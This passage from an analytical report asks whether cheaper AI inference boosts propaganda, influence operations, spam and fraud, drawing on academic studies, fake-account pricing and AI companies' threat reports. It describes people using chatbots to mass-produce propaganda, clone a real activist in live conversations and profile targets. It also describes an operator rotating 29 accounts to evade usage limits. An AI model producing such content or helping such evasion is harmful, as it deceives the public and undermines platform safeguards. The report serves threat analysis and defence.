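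Kapoor and Narayanan make an exception for fake pornography and for scams that use a cloned voice, because these can do serious harm without reaching a large audience. The exception should also cover the thief in Carlini and colleagues' experiments, who searches a stolen archive for secrets and needs no audience. So the distribution argument applies to propaganda and bulk messaging, but much less to crimes against one person at a time.

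After the 2024 American election, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) recalled their prediction that AI would not cause a "misinformation apocalypse". They concluded in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* that political misinformation "is not an AI problem".

### Demand, quality and personalization

More misinformation does more harm only if people want more of it than they can already find. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that they don't. False stories are plentiful, free and easy to make, yet the average internet user reads very few of them. A small and very active group reads most of them. Its members differ from other users in their distrust of institutions and strong partisanship, not in their access to false stories. Similarly, conspiracy theories are available online everywhere but are more popular in more corrupt countries. Because people have limited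 attention, extra false stories may go unread.

This argument works best for articles and videos that people choose to look at. Fake comments also reach people who weren't looking for misinformation. Someone who opens a news story about a new factory, for example, may find forty fake comments opposing it. Schroeder and colleagues' warning about synthetic consensus concerns this kind of exposure, which weak demand for false stories does little to prevent.

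On the quality of misinformation, Simon, Altay and Mercier point out that Photoshop has long allowed people to make convincing fakes, and that many propagandists don't bother. A polished fake can even look less authentic. AI also helps journalists, and people read far more reliable news than misinformation, so misinformation's appeal would have to grow 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable news to shift the balance toward misinformation.

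That is a high bar, because misinformation would have to overtake reliable news to clear it. Suppose false stories make up 2 percent of the news people read. They would have to increase roughly fiftyfold to equal the rest, so even doubling the amount of false material people read would fall far short. In their 2025 follow-up, *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay also concede that cheap, fast production probably helps misinformation producers more than newsrooms, which have reputations to protect. They still think this advantage matters little, because people share false stories that fit their views whether or not they are well made.

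Simon, Altay and Mercier give several reasons to doubt that AI will make personalized misinformation much more effective. Better writing does not improve the systems that deliver targeted messages, reaching each person costs as much as before, and studies of targeted political advertising found small effects. They also noted that models had no direct information about individual users. That last reason is weaker now, because a model can read 2,000 of someone's posts for less than a cent. But Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments still support their conclusion, since using personal data added less than half a point to the persuasive effect.

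A footnote to the 2023 paper sets aside as "entirely speculative" the possibility that chatbots will form relationships with people on social media and then start feeding them misinformation. The paper's case against personalization therefore doesn't cover one of the uses that long contexts would help most. By 2025, Simon and Altay had added relationships with AI to their list of common worries. The 2023 paper also relies mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and it could not rule out larger harms elsewhere.

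*Don't Panic (Yet)* came after a run of elections in which nearly half the world's population could vote. Simon and Altay conclude that AI did not have the large effects people had predicted. They call the need to reach people and hold their attention "the main bottleneck", and cite an experiment in which even a large volume of paid advertising had minimal effect. The campaign showed about 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months.

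They also cite a figure that can stand in for the response of harm to output in the harm formula. In an analysis of 751 short-term estimates for consumer brands, spending 1 percent more on advertising raised sales by 0.12 percent on average, and the median was 0.05 percent. With that average in the earlier invented example, a 3 percent rise in output would raise harm by 0.36 percent instead of 1.5 percent. Propaganda may work differently from consumer advertising, but its response could be even smaller, because brands pay to have their advertisements seen, while extra posts from an unknown account may get no viewers.

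### One prompt, very different audiences

Ben Nimmo, who investigates misuse of OpenAI's models for the company, has argued from the cases he sees that influence operations still struggle with distribution. When OpenAI first announced that it had removed such operations, in May 2024, he said they still faced "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it". According to Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations*, he thought AI helped them produce more text and translate it better, but gave them no credible way to put it in front of people. In October 2025, Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* reported a similar observation from OpenAI, that the people it caught were mostly improving their existing tactics and had rarely invented new ones.

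OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) has the clearest example. Someone linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, used a single prompt to generate seven tweets, and six accounts on X each posted one of them. The most popular tweet got more than 150,000 views, from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least popular got 57, from an account with 827. That is about 700 times as many followers and about 2,600 times as many views. The tweets differed in wording and perhaps in timing, but that could hardly explain such a gap. OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably mattered more than the AI-written text. In another of OpenAI's cases, a romance scam appears to have found many of its targets through paid advertisements.

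OpenAI has an interest in finding that its product was not decisive, and it can report only the operations it catches, which may be the clumsier ones. Still, the view counts came from X, and anyone can compare them with the follower counts. In a similar case from August 2026, OpenAI described a campaign from Russia that had built an elaborate fake research institute but apparently reached only small audiences. Nimmo himself warned against complacency in 2024, because operations can fail for years and then suddenly break out "if nobody's looking for them".

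### What a fake account costs

Propagandists need accounts to post from, and those have a market price. Most platforms ask a new user to enter a code sent by text message to a phone number. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards and virtual phone numbers sell these codes to people who want fake accounts. Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built an index that tracks the price of these codes daily across more than 500 platforms and 197 countries. They describe it in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, December 2025).

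The researchers identified 17 vendors and concentrated on the ten with the most web traffic. According to the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology*, they then looked for vendors that openly published both their prices and the number of codes in stock. The index averages the prices and gives more weight to offers with more stock:

*average price = Σ (price × stock) ÷ Σ stock*

If one vendor has 9,000 codes at 5 cents and another has 1,000 at $1, the average price is 14.5 cents. The index therefore mostly reflects the codes that are easiest to get, which may not be the best ones. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, only 21 percent of attempts worked with one large provider, compared with over 90 percent with another. Much of the difference came from cheap virtual numbers, which many platforms recognise and block. A 10-cent code with a 21 percent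 success rate costs about 48 cents per verified account if the buyer also pays for the failures.

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. The table compares each price with the number of posts a model could write for the same money, assuming 40 tokens per post and a 1,000-token prompt.

| Verification | Price (US dollars) | Posts with GPT-6 Luna | Posts with Claude Fable 5.2 |
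|---|---|---|---|
| X, all countries | 0.10 | 830 | 10 |
| United States, all platforms | 0.26 | 2,200 | 27 |
| Telegram, all countries | 0.89 | 7,400 | 93 |
| WhatsApp, all countries | 1.02 | 8,500 | 106 |
| Australia, all platforms | 3.24 | 27,000 | 340 |
| Japan, all platforms | 4.93 | 41,000 | 510 |

Whether the account or the text costs more depends on the model and how long the account lasts. OpenAI found one operation's instructions for each fake account to post 20 times a day. At that rate, an account that X removes after a week would have made 140 posts. Verifying it would cost 10 cents. The text would cost 1.7 cents with Luna, a cheap model, or $1.34 with Fable 5.2, a top model, which is over ten times the cost of verification.

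Suppose a campaign uses a thousand accounts on X, and each posts 20 times a day for 30 days, making 600,000 posts in total. The table uses X's average verification price and the earlier estimate of 7.3 cents for a person to review each draft.

| Item | Cost (US dollars) |
|---|---|
| Accounts that last all month | 100 |
| Accounts that last one day and need replacing | 3,000 |
| Inference with GPT-6 Luna | 72 |
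| Inference with Claude Fable 5.2 | 5,760 |
| A person reviewing every draft | 43,800 |

An operator who used Luna, skipped the review and kept the accounts all month would pay $172. This leaves out the costs of the computers and internet connections needed to run the accounts, and of the person who manages them. Even so, $172 would not stop a government and would stop very few individuals. Something other than the price of text or of unused accounts must keep campaigns small.

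If accounts were scarce, their price should jump when demand does. The Cambridge team looked at prices on eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. The price of a verification rose by an average of 12 percent on Telegram and 15 percent on WhatsApp, while prices on Facebook and Instagram showed no link to elections. The researchers think this is because Telegram and WhatsApp show which country a user's phone number is from, so an operation has to buy local numbers. Vendors keep millions of verifications in stock for the United States and Britain. But prices in Japan and Australia suggest that price can be an obstacle where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID.

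The sceptics' argument about accounts therefore needs narrowing. A new account is cheap, but it comes without followers, and the Rybar tweets suggest that followers make most of the difference. WhatsApp checks phone numbers, and the Jerusalem Post quotes it as saying that it also screens users by "technical and behavioral signals".

### What happened with email spam

Email spam raised the same question years ago, because spammers could send one template to millions of people at very little cost. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich and colleagues (2008) measured how many people responded by taking over part of Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changing the links in its emails to lead to a harmless copy of an online pharmacy. Over 26 days, the computers sent about 350 million pharmacy emails, and mail servers accepted fewer than a quarter of them. The site received about 10,500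 visits, and 28 people tried to buy something, or one for every 12.5 million emails sent. Their orders would have been worth about $2,700.

Spammers also had to collect the money. For *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko and colleagues (2011) bought goods from shops advertised in spam and traced which banks handled the payments. Three banks handled payments for over 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in their study. A spammer could replace a blocked web address cheaply within hours, but finding a new bank was slow and expensive. The team therefore thought pressure on banks would hurt spammers more than blocking their emails or websites.

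Both studies support the sceptics. Writing the text cost almost nothing, but spammers still depended on a tiny number of customers and a handful of banks. But *Spamalytics* shows that a small cost can matter a lot when hardly anyone responds. Sending spam cost a little under $80 per million emails, so 350 million would have cost more than $25,000, about ten times what the orders were worth. Kanich and colleagues calculated that paying someone else to send the emails would make sense only if the price fell twentyfold. They suspected that the network's operators were sending spam for their own shops.

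The cost of inference could be a similar limit. The orders came to about $7.80 per million emails. If GPT-6 Luna wrote a different 100-token email for every recipient, its output would cost $50 per million emails, and the response rate would have to rise more than sixfold to cover that. If the price fell tenfold, the output would cost $5, less than the value of the orders. At 2008 response rates, cheaper inference could therefore determine whether spammers personalize every message. They could avoid most of the cost by having Luna write 1,000 versions for 5 cents and sending each one to 350,000 people.

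### Can volume replace an audience?

Social media platforms don't charge for posts, so a propagandist who posts enough might build an audience a few people at a time. In the $172 campaign, each post costs about 0.03 cents, including its share of the account. The cheapest YouTube advertisements that Chen and colleagues priced cost 0.27 cents per view. The propagandist would beat that price even if real people saw only one post in nine.

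This is a serious problem for the claim that AI does not reduce the cost of distribution. A sceptic could answer that scrolling past a comment is worth much less than watching an advertisement to the end, and that platforms would notice and remove a campaign on this scale. View counts can also mislead because fake views are cheap. The Cambridge index cites a NATO-affiliated study in which €10 bought 90,000 fake views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments. The answer depends on how many real people would see a campaign's 600,000th post, and neither side offers an estimate. Chen and colleagues say that flooding social media might be more cost-effective than chatbot conversations, but they did not test this.

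The amount of attention a propagandist can buy is also limited. Chen and colleagues estimate that if half of American adults saw their paid invitation to talk to a chatbot, about 1.1 million people would exchange at least two messages with it, and 57,000 would change their opinion. Each changed opinion cost less among participants recruited through a survey company, but the company had only about 110,000 active users in the country, enough for 5,500 changed opinions. Once a propagandist has exhausted an audience like this, cheaper inference doesn't make it larger.

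### Longer-lived accounts

Cheap AI-generated text could help with distribution by letting accounts avoid removal long enough to gain followers. Schroeder and colleagues explain that platforms usually find coordinated accounts by looking for behaviour too similar to be a coincidence, so accounts that all write differently are harder to detect than accounts that copy and paste. Older propaganda networks repeated themselves because writing a separate post for every account took too much labour, but a model can now do that writing.

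Their argument follows from how detectors work, but they don't measure how much longer such accounts last. Kapoor and Narayanan, by contrast, expect varied wording to make phishing emails harder to detect "only slightly (if at all)", since filters also examine the sender and any link or attachment. Comments often contain no link, so a platform may have less evidence than an email filter does, but it can still check when accounts were created and how they behave. The Cambridge researchers mention a study that uncovered 1,140 accounts on X using generative AI to hold automated conversations, so varied text doesn't guarantee that an account will escape detection.

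If different wording helped an X account last for 200 posts instead of 100, the operator would save 0.05 cents per post on verification, or 10 cents over the account's life. Keeping the account's followers would be worth far more. Writing a new post with Luna already costs only 0.012 cents, about a quarter of the saving per post, so an operator who wants varied text has little reason to wait for a lower price.

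### Reaching people through chatbots and search

A propagandist could also reach readers through search engines and chatbots, which collect pages from across the web. People who would never visit a propaganda site may trust an answer based on one. Schroeder and colleagues call attempts to influence models this way "LLM grooming". They think the Pravda network is already doing it. One of their reasons is that its sites are awkward to use and get few human visitors.

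Those features are decent evidence of what the network's operators want, but they don't show that chatbots repeat the articles or that anyone believes what the chatbots repeat. Simon and Altay expect a limited effect because most people get their political news from a few sources they trust, and only 7 percent were using generative AI for news in 2025. But they say AI-generated content could matter more in a "data void", a subject with little other content about it. For example, if someone searches for a little-known local official, the only page they find might be one that makes a false claim.

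This route does not require followers, so it weakens the distribution argument more than longer-lived accounts do. It gives less support to the warning about cheaper inference, because the articles already cost little to produce. At the earlier estimate of 0.15 cents per article, rewriting a million articles with Claude Haiku 5.5 would cost $1,500, and the Pravda network's duplicated articles cost even less. A long context also adds nothing to an article that a crawler collects once.

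### Newcomers and existing audiences

Most of the evidence about limits concerns states and their contractors, who could already afford writers. The Chinese effort that OpenAI described in February had at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and someone linked to Rybar drafted a proposal for campaigns in Africa with an annual budget of up to $600,000. Getting text for free would change little for either. A person working alone has no staff to write for them, so a model could raise their output from a few posts a day to thousands.

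*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a political science preprint, combines this point with the sceptics' view. It predicts that most people will still read little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult, but that AI will have some of its largest political effects by relaxing limits on production and monitoring for "lower-capacity actors". This is a forecast based on existing research, and the sceptics' evidence doesn't rule it out, because studies of large campaigns can't show how many small ones never started.

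Most newcomers lack both writers and followers, though, and a model supplies only the writing. The people who gain most may be those who already have an audience but few staff, such as a local politician or a popular influencer. Schroeder and colleagues note that domestic politicians and parties are now major sources of disinformation, and they don't need fake accounts to be heard. Even politicians may not use the AI tools available to them. Simon and Altay cite a review of the 2024 American election by a Democratic-aligned group, which found that most campaign teams used AI for small jobs such as drafting emails, and that many staff didn't know how to do more with it.

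An influencer who wanted 1,000 extra posts a month could get them from GPT-6 Luna for 12 cents. Halving the price of inference would save them only 6 cents, so the price of text gives a newcomer no reason to wait. Price still matters to the small group that needs a top model for long, slow conversations, but a lower price helps them only if they have already found people willing to talk.

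## What have influence operations done with cheaper AI?

In September 2023, the Russian-backed propaganda site DCWeekly began using a language model to produce its articles. Researchers later collected almost everything it had published before and after the switch, which gives the closest thing available to a before-and-after measurement of AI in a real influence operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 22,889 articles the site posted between April and November 2023.

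DCWeekly posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. Its operators planted fabricated stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine, among many ordinary articles that made the site look real. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of Congress, repeated one story claiming that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts.

Until 20 September, the ordinary articles were copies, mostly from the Russian state broadcaster RT and The Gateway Pundit, a partisan American site. After that, they still had the same facts, quotations and pictures as articles elsewhere, but the wording was new. One carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Others included the model's notes on the slant the operators had asked for, such as favouring Republicans, so presumably nobody was checking every draft. The operators also had the model score possible source articles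 for importance.

The site's daily output rose 2.4-fold after it switched to AI. Output had slowed in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before that as their baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase. The operators also drew on more sources, because they could use the model to translate Russian state media and add a slant to mainstream stories from Fox News. Coverage of guns and crime increased, even after the researchers allowed for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

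To measure breadth, Wack and colleagues used software that estimates how much of each article belongs to each of 28 topics, and calculated the entropy:

*H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of the article that belongs to topic *i*. An article on a single topic scores zero, and an even mixture scores highest. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which the researchers interpret as a wider range of topics on the site. But they averaged the scores of individual articles, so the rise means that articles mixed more topics on average. A site whose articles were each only about sports or only about war would score zero, even though it covered both topics. The longer list of sources is better evidence that the site's range widened.

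The researchers then showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the site began using AI and ten published after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The model's articles were therefore roughly as persuasive as the propaganda the site had previously copied from other outlets.

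Cheaper writing probably doesn't explain the 2.4-fold increase, because having a model rewrite an article costs more than copying it, so the price of each ordinary article probably went up. The operators gained original text with a slant of their choice, drawn from a larger pool of sources. Wack and colleagues do not know what the site cost to run, and cannot rule out that its operators changed something else at the same time, such as the number of staff.

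Later price cuts would have saved DCWeekly little. At 5,000 tokens per article and GPT-4's launch price of $37.50 per million tokens, rewriting all 22,889 articles would have cost about $4,300. Free inference could have saved the operators roughly that much over eight months, plus whatever they spent scoring articles they didn't use.

### How far the content spread

Wack and colleagues measured output, not readership. The best public evidence on reach comes from AI companies, which investigate users who break their rules and publish some of the cases. OpenAI and Anthropic both rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from One to Six. In Category One, the content stayed in one community on one platform. In Category Two, it appeared in several places, but there is no sign that it spread beyond the operation's own network. In Category Three, it reached several communities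 on several platforms, and in Category Four, mainstream media carried it. The highest categories require broader public attention or an effect on policy.

The table lists 13 ratings from 2026. In February, OpenAI rated the campaigns in Argentina and Africa and the Rybar network. In June, it rated two Chinese campaigns together in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), and in August it rated a fake research institute in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). The other eight ratings are from Anthropic's September threat report.

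| Category | Operation | Main channels |
|---|---|---|
| One | Praise for a Kenyan minister | Fake accounts and local influencers |
| One | Chinese campaigns on US data centers and tariffs | Fake X accounts |
| Two | French advertising firm, many countries | About 70 fake news sites |
| Two | Turkish firm targeting Malaysian voters | About 1,000 fake X accounts |
| Two | Exiled Iranian opposition group | Its own broadcasters and social media |
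| Three | Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Facebook, YouTube and TikTok videos |
| Three | Iranian state institutions | Sympathetic channels on Iranian apps |
| Three | UAE campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | About 300 fake influencer accounts |
| Three (low) | Russian "International Burke Institute" | Social media posts and Telegram channels |
| Three (high) | Rybar, a Russian network | Established accounts with large followings |
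| Four (low) | Defence of an alleged cult leader in Argentina | Articles on regional news sites |
| Four (low) | Russian campaign in Africa | Articles on African news sites |
| Four | Russian campaign in the Central African Republic | FM radio |

All three operations in Category Four reached that category through existing news outlets. The French firm, by contrast, published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and promoted them with more than 250 fake commenting accounts. Most of the articles still drew little visible response.

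A Russian speaker in the capital of the Central African Republic used Claude to produce daily content for a radio station, Radio Lengo Songo. According to an investigation that Anthropic cites, the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded the station in 2017. Claude also wrote employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and recommended which staff to keep or fire. Claude made the station easier to run, but the station already had a frequency and listeners before then.

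Across its nine cases, Anthropic found the widest real audiences where state media distributed the content. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn local news and opposition posts into Russian-language articles, and an RT employee used it to write captions and scripts for live television. The results ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to text that aired.

The ratings are rough. They measure where content spreads, not how many people see it or whether it changes their minds. The Argentine campaign's Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions, but the campaign is in Category Four because regional news sites published some of its articles. Rybar's main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers, but the network is only in Category Three. The companies may also apply the categories inconsistently. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi campaign in Category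 Three despite finding no evidence that it reached anyone beyond the channels that posted it, which seems closer to Category Two.

Comparisons within a single campaign are more informative. In October, OpenAI described an Iranian operation that used seven fake journalists. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that about a dozen publications ran nearly 100 of their articles, and that one of these outlets had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated comments in bulk, which attracted few likes, views or replies. Cheap text can't explain the difference, because the operators had the same model for both jobs, but only the articles had editors who agreed to publish them.

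A Chinese unit also got little engagement from posting in large volume. It claimed more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms in a status report that its author asked ChatGPT to polish. OpenAI notes that fewer than 150 of those posts, or less than 0.3 percent, received more than 300 shares or comments.

### More work from fewer people

The case that cheaper AI helps influence operations is stronger when it comes to how much content they produce. In Bangladesh, one person wrote a program that called Claude in fixed batches, each producing 15 headlines, three false stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. The person made at least 300 stories and 1,500 headlines this way, aimed at rural supporters of the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. Other software turned the text into videos and scheduled them on YouTube up to a month ahead. Anthropic found no sign that the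 party directed or paid for the work.

In Kenya, one operator ordered political tweets in batches of exactly 50 and used the same routine to advertise retail brands. The three Iranian institutions had Claude write operating manuals, persona systems and target databases that would otherwise have needed an office full of staff. These examples suggest that a model can greatly raise one person's output, but nobody measured how much the same people produced without one. DCWeekly has a proper baseline, but its output per person can't be calculated because nobody knows how many people ran it.

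Comparing AI operations with older troll farms can be misleading. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* puts the Internet Research Agency's output around the 2016 American election at almost 1,000 pieces a week, from a team of 400. That is only 2.5 pieces per person per week, yet the agency expected its Twitter staff to write five or six tweets an hour. The output and staffing figures can't cover the same work, so dividing one by the other would make any AI operation look far too productive by comparison.

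Large operations still have large staffs. The Chinese official whose reports OpenAI saw claimed to have 300 operators in one province alone, as well as locally run AI models. In Anthropic's report, the clearest case of AI replacing workers involves surveillance. A Chinese intelligence unit that monitors religious affairs once had many teams of analysts, but now has a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. The work is mostly reading and, unlike influence operations, doesn't require winning an audience.

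Higher output per person also makes it easier to sell influence as a service. C. Shawn Eib, head of investigations at the disinformation-detection firm Alethea, said in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI had lowered the "cost of entry" enough for many more firms to offer such work. The French firm, which fits his description, registered the domains for its sites within ten weeks, ran them on shared infrastructure, and sometimes rewrote the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences. The Turkish firm built and sold access to a system covering all 222 Malaysian parliamentary constituencies.

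A supplier like this can spread the cost of its sites, software and fake accounts over many clients, so a politician who wants a single campaign pays only a share. Clients can also deny any involvement. Of these cases, this one provides the best evidence that AI brings in newcomers, but Eib was talking about generative AI in general. Token prices also probably don't limit a firm that can already afford a thousand fake accounts.

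The social media analytics company Graphika studied nine established influence operations, including some it links to China and Russia, and found that all of them had increased their use of generative AI. They often used it badly, according to NBC News' *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025).

### Memory files and a cloned activist

Long contexts played a small part in most of these cases because the operators used notes instead. Anthropic found that operations increasingly keep their instructions in persistent memory files, which the model reads at the start of each session. The UAE operator reused a file stating the campaign's mission across hundreds of sessions. Others stored lists of banned words and approved sources. With shared files, people could produce matching content without coordinating or even knowing who else was involved.

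Such files cost very little to read. If the UAE operator's file was 5,000 tokens long and the model read it 300 times (both figures are invented), the total would be 1.5 million tokens, or $12 with Claude Fable 5.2 at the full input price. Prompt caching could lower this to well under a dollar if the sessions came close together, but the saving would matter little to a campaign managing 300 fake influencers.

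People whom Anthropic links to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, came closest to creating the long-lived personas that Schroeder and colleagues warn about. They gave a shared AI agent about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and had it copy his style in live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators also analysed 51,944 archived messages from these conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

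Assuming 40 tokens per post or message, the activist's posts total about 336,000 tokens and the archived messages 2.1 million, though Persian text may need more. Reading everything once with Fable 5.2 would cost about $19, but the group must have used a different Claude model, since Anthropic found no Fable models in its influence cases. A person reading the archived messages at 250 words a minute would need more than 100 hours. The model therefore saved the group weeks of work, while a further price cut could save it at most $19 per full reading.

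The conversations would add to the cost, especially if the agent reread a contact's whole history before every reply. But the group had paid staff, a committee that approved content, and its own television and radio outlets, so the price of long contexts was probably a minor concern. Anthropic could not confirm how many real people the group's social media accounts engaged, and rated the operation Category Two.

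### The 2026 midterms

Foreign governments tried to influence the US congressional elections of 3 November 2026. In September, NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026) summarised a New York Times report that Russia had launched new online operations, some using AI-generated disinformation. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) cited sources who said that Russia had been the most aggressive and that China and Iran were also active. Officials worried that these countries would use AI to plan whole campaigns, as they had elsewhere, but in mid-October it was not clear that they were doing so.

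On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated claims from the video. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that a chatbot can give a false claim more credibility than any social media post.

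This campaign is firmer evidence than the Pravda network that propaganda can reach people through chatbots, because here the chatbots did repeat the falsehoods. But the campaign needed only one convincing fake at the right moment, so the price of generating text in bulk mattered little.

Operators also kept trying high-volume campaigns. X took down a network of 200,000 accounts. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill, who worked on the DCWeekly study, discuss the takedown with Jackson and Hendrix (2026) in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. Warren and Linvill's new study follows invented stories about Zelenskyy from the Russian campaign Storm-1516 as they spread through social media and into Google searches. By their account, the campaign aims mostly to change what people talk about, not what they believe.

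If that is right, experiments that measure changes of opinion miss part of the effect. A false story could take up a week of public debate even if most people rejected it, and an operator who only wants attention can tolerate clumsy text. Volume might then matter more than the persuasion research suggests, because each new story is another chance to get attention. The story still has to reach people who will argue about it, so posts that nobody sees would still fail, however many there were.

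Reports of attempts are not evidence that anyone's vote changed. In October, DiResta concluded that generative AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains in question. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes weakening cooperation between federal officials and their state and industry partners before the vote, which may have made the government less able to notice such campaigns.

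### Did the price matter?

None of the operators in these cases needed to spend much on inference. The table shows estimated costs for some of their text, in US dollars at late-2026 prices. The estimates are based on 5,000 tokens per rewritten article, a 1,000-token prompt for each 40-token post, and 10,000 output tokens for each of the Bangladeshi operator's roughly 100 batches.

| Output | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
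|---|---|---|
| DCWeekly, 22,889 articles | 34 | 2,750 |
| French firm, 8,913 articles | 13 | 1,070 |
| Chinese unit, 50,000 posts | 6 | 480 |
| Bangladeshi operator, 300 stories with headlines and image prompts | 0.50 | 40 |

Even if these estimates are ten times too low, the cheap model would cost at most a few hundred dollars for any of these jobs. The best model's price might matter to the Bangladeshi operator, who worked alone, but the operator wanted stories simple enough for "even village people" to understand, and writing those does not obviously require the best model.

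Several operators copied existing text, which cost even less than generating it with AI. The "International Burke Institute" presented itself as a group of experts in Israel. It listed at least three of the Council on Foreign Relations' current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute, according to the Council's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The operators wanted the authority of real academic work, and they used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the site.

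Another pro-Russian campaign, Operation Overload, used free AI tools to produce fake content. It then emailed the fakes to hundreds of newsrooms and fact-checkers and asked them to investigate, according to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. A fact-checker who publishes a correction also shows the fake to a new audience. Although the content was free to make, the operators still put effort into getting others to distribute it.

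Other operators spent money on people. The Russian campaign in Latin America that OpenAI exposed in October hired local researchers for a fake research centre, apparently without their knowing whom they worked for. The researchers, rather than a model, seem to have produced much of what the centre published. The campaign also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, and some of its false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI said the Russian and Iranian campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

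The Chinese operators in OpenAI's June report used VPNs to reach ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not offer in China, even though they could have downloaded an open-weight Chinese model. OpenAI doesn't know why. They may have wanted better English or an easier tool, but they do not seem to have been looking for the lowest price per token.

Many of these users may not have paid by the token. Someone with a free or fixed-price chatbot account pays nothing extra for another post until the account reaches its usage limit, so cheaper inference would help them only if the provider raised that limit. The Bangladeshi operator switched among 29 Claude accounts partly to get around usage limits. Operators can also lose accounts to bans, which a lower token price does not prevent.

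Cheap AI still seems to have made a difference. One person could hardly have written, illustrated and scheduled the whole Bangladeshi campaign by hand, and DCWeekly's rise in output is hard to explain without the model. But the large saving came from using a model at all, which DCWeekly began doing in 2023 with one that is now obsolete.

### What threat reports miss

Tisler (2026), in *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence*, writes that threat reports from technology firms and independent monitors offer only "a glimpse" of changing tactics. AI companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says its examples are the most notable and novel it found, not typical misuse. The number of published cases therefore can't show whether influence operations are becoming more common as prices fall. A rise could just as well come from better detection or a larger investigations team.

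Each company also sees only part of an operation. Anthropic can see a user plan a campaign and write its content, but must rely on public sources and other companies once the content is online. OpenAI saw an even smaller part of a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan the campaign, and ChatGPT refused. Later that month, the user asked it to polish a status report, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI found matching posts online, most of which got almost no attention.

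The same user's reports mention teams that had tried DeepSeek and Qwen models on their own machines. Operators who run models themselves benefit most directly from cache compression, but Anthropic and OpenAI cannot see this use. If lower memory requirements had let these operators do much more, the two companies' threat reports would be unlikely to show it.

The low reach ratings may understate what the operations could have achieved, because the companies cut many of them short. Anthropic banned the French firm before its sites could build an audience. Most of the firm's fake accounts dated from June and July 2025, and it might have done better with another year. The Chinese unit, however, had already made its 50,000 posts, and it isn't clear that a longer run would have made them more popular.

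No published case separates the effect of price from the effect of better models. Between DCWeekly's switch in 2023 and the cases of 2026, models became cheaper, more fluent, better at foreign languages and able to run software. An operator who produced more in 2026 could have been responding to any of these changes. Operators also rarely mention what they spend on models. The $600,000 budget in the Rybar proposal was for a team that would also recruit local agents and organise large events, so we can't tell from it what the inference would cost.

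AI companies could fill part of this gap from their own records. They know how many tokens each banned account used and when prices changed, so they could check whether people running influence operations generated more with the same model after its price fell. The evidence would be clearest for accounts that pay by the token. Companies could then estimate how strongly misusers' output responds to price. The argument about cheaper inference depends on this response, and nobody has yet measured it.

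## Has cheaper AI changed fraud, phishing and junk content?

Fraudsters have more reason than state propagandists to respond to a lower price. A propaganda office spends the budget it gets, and nobody there can say what one more post earned. A fraudster can count the money coming in, keeps whatever is left after costs, and soon drops a method that loses money. Approaching one more person pays when:

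*success rate × takings per victim > cost per target*

In the earlier example, a 200-exchange conversation cost $6 without prompt caching and $0.60 with it. Suppose a fraudster spends the same amounts on each target, and each victim pays $500. At $6 per target, the fraudster breaks even if 1.2 percent of targets pay. At $0.60, 0.12 percent is enough. A group in which one person in 500 would fall for the fraud is therefore profitable only at the lower cost.

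### Why scammers drive most people away

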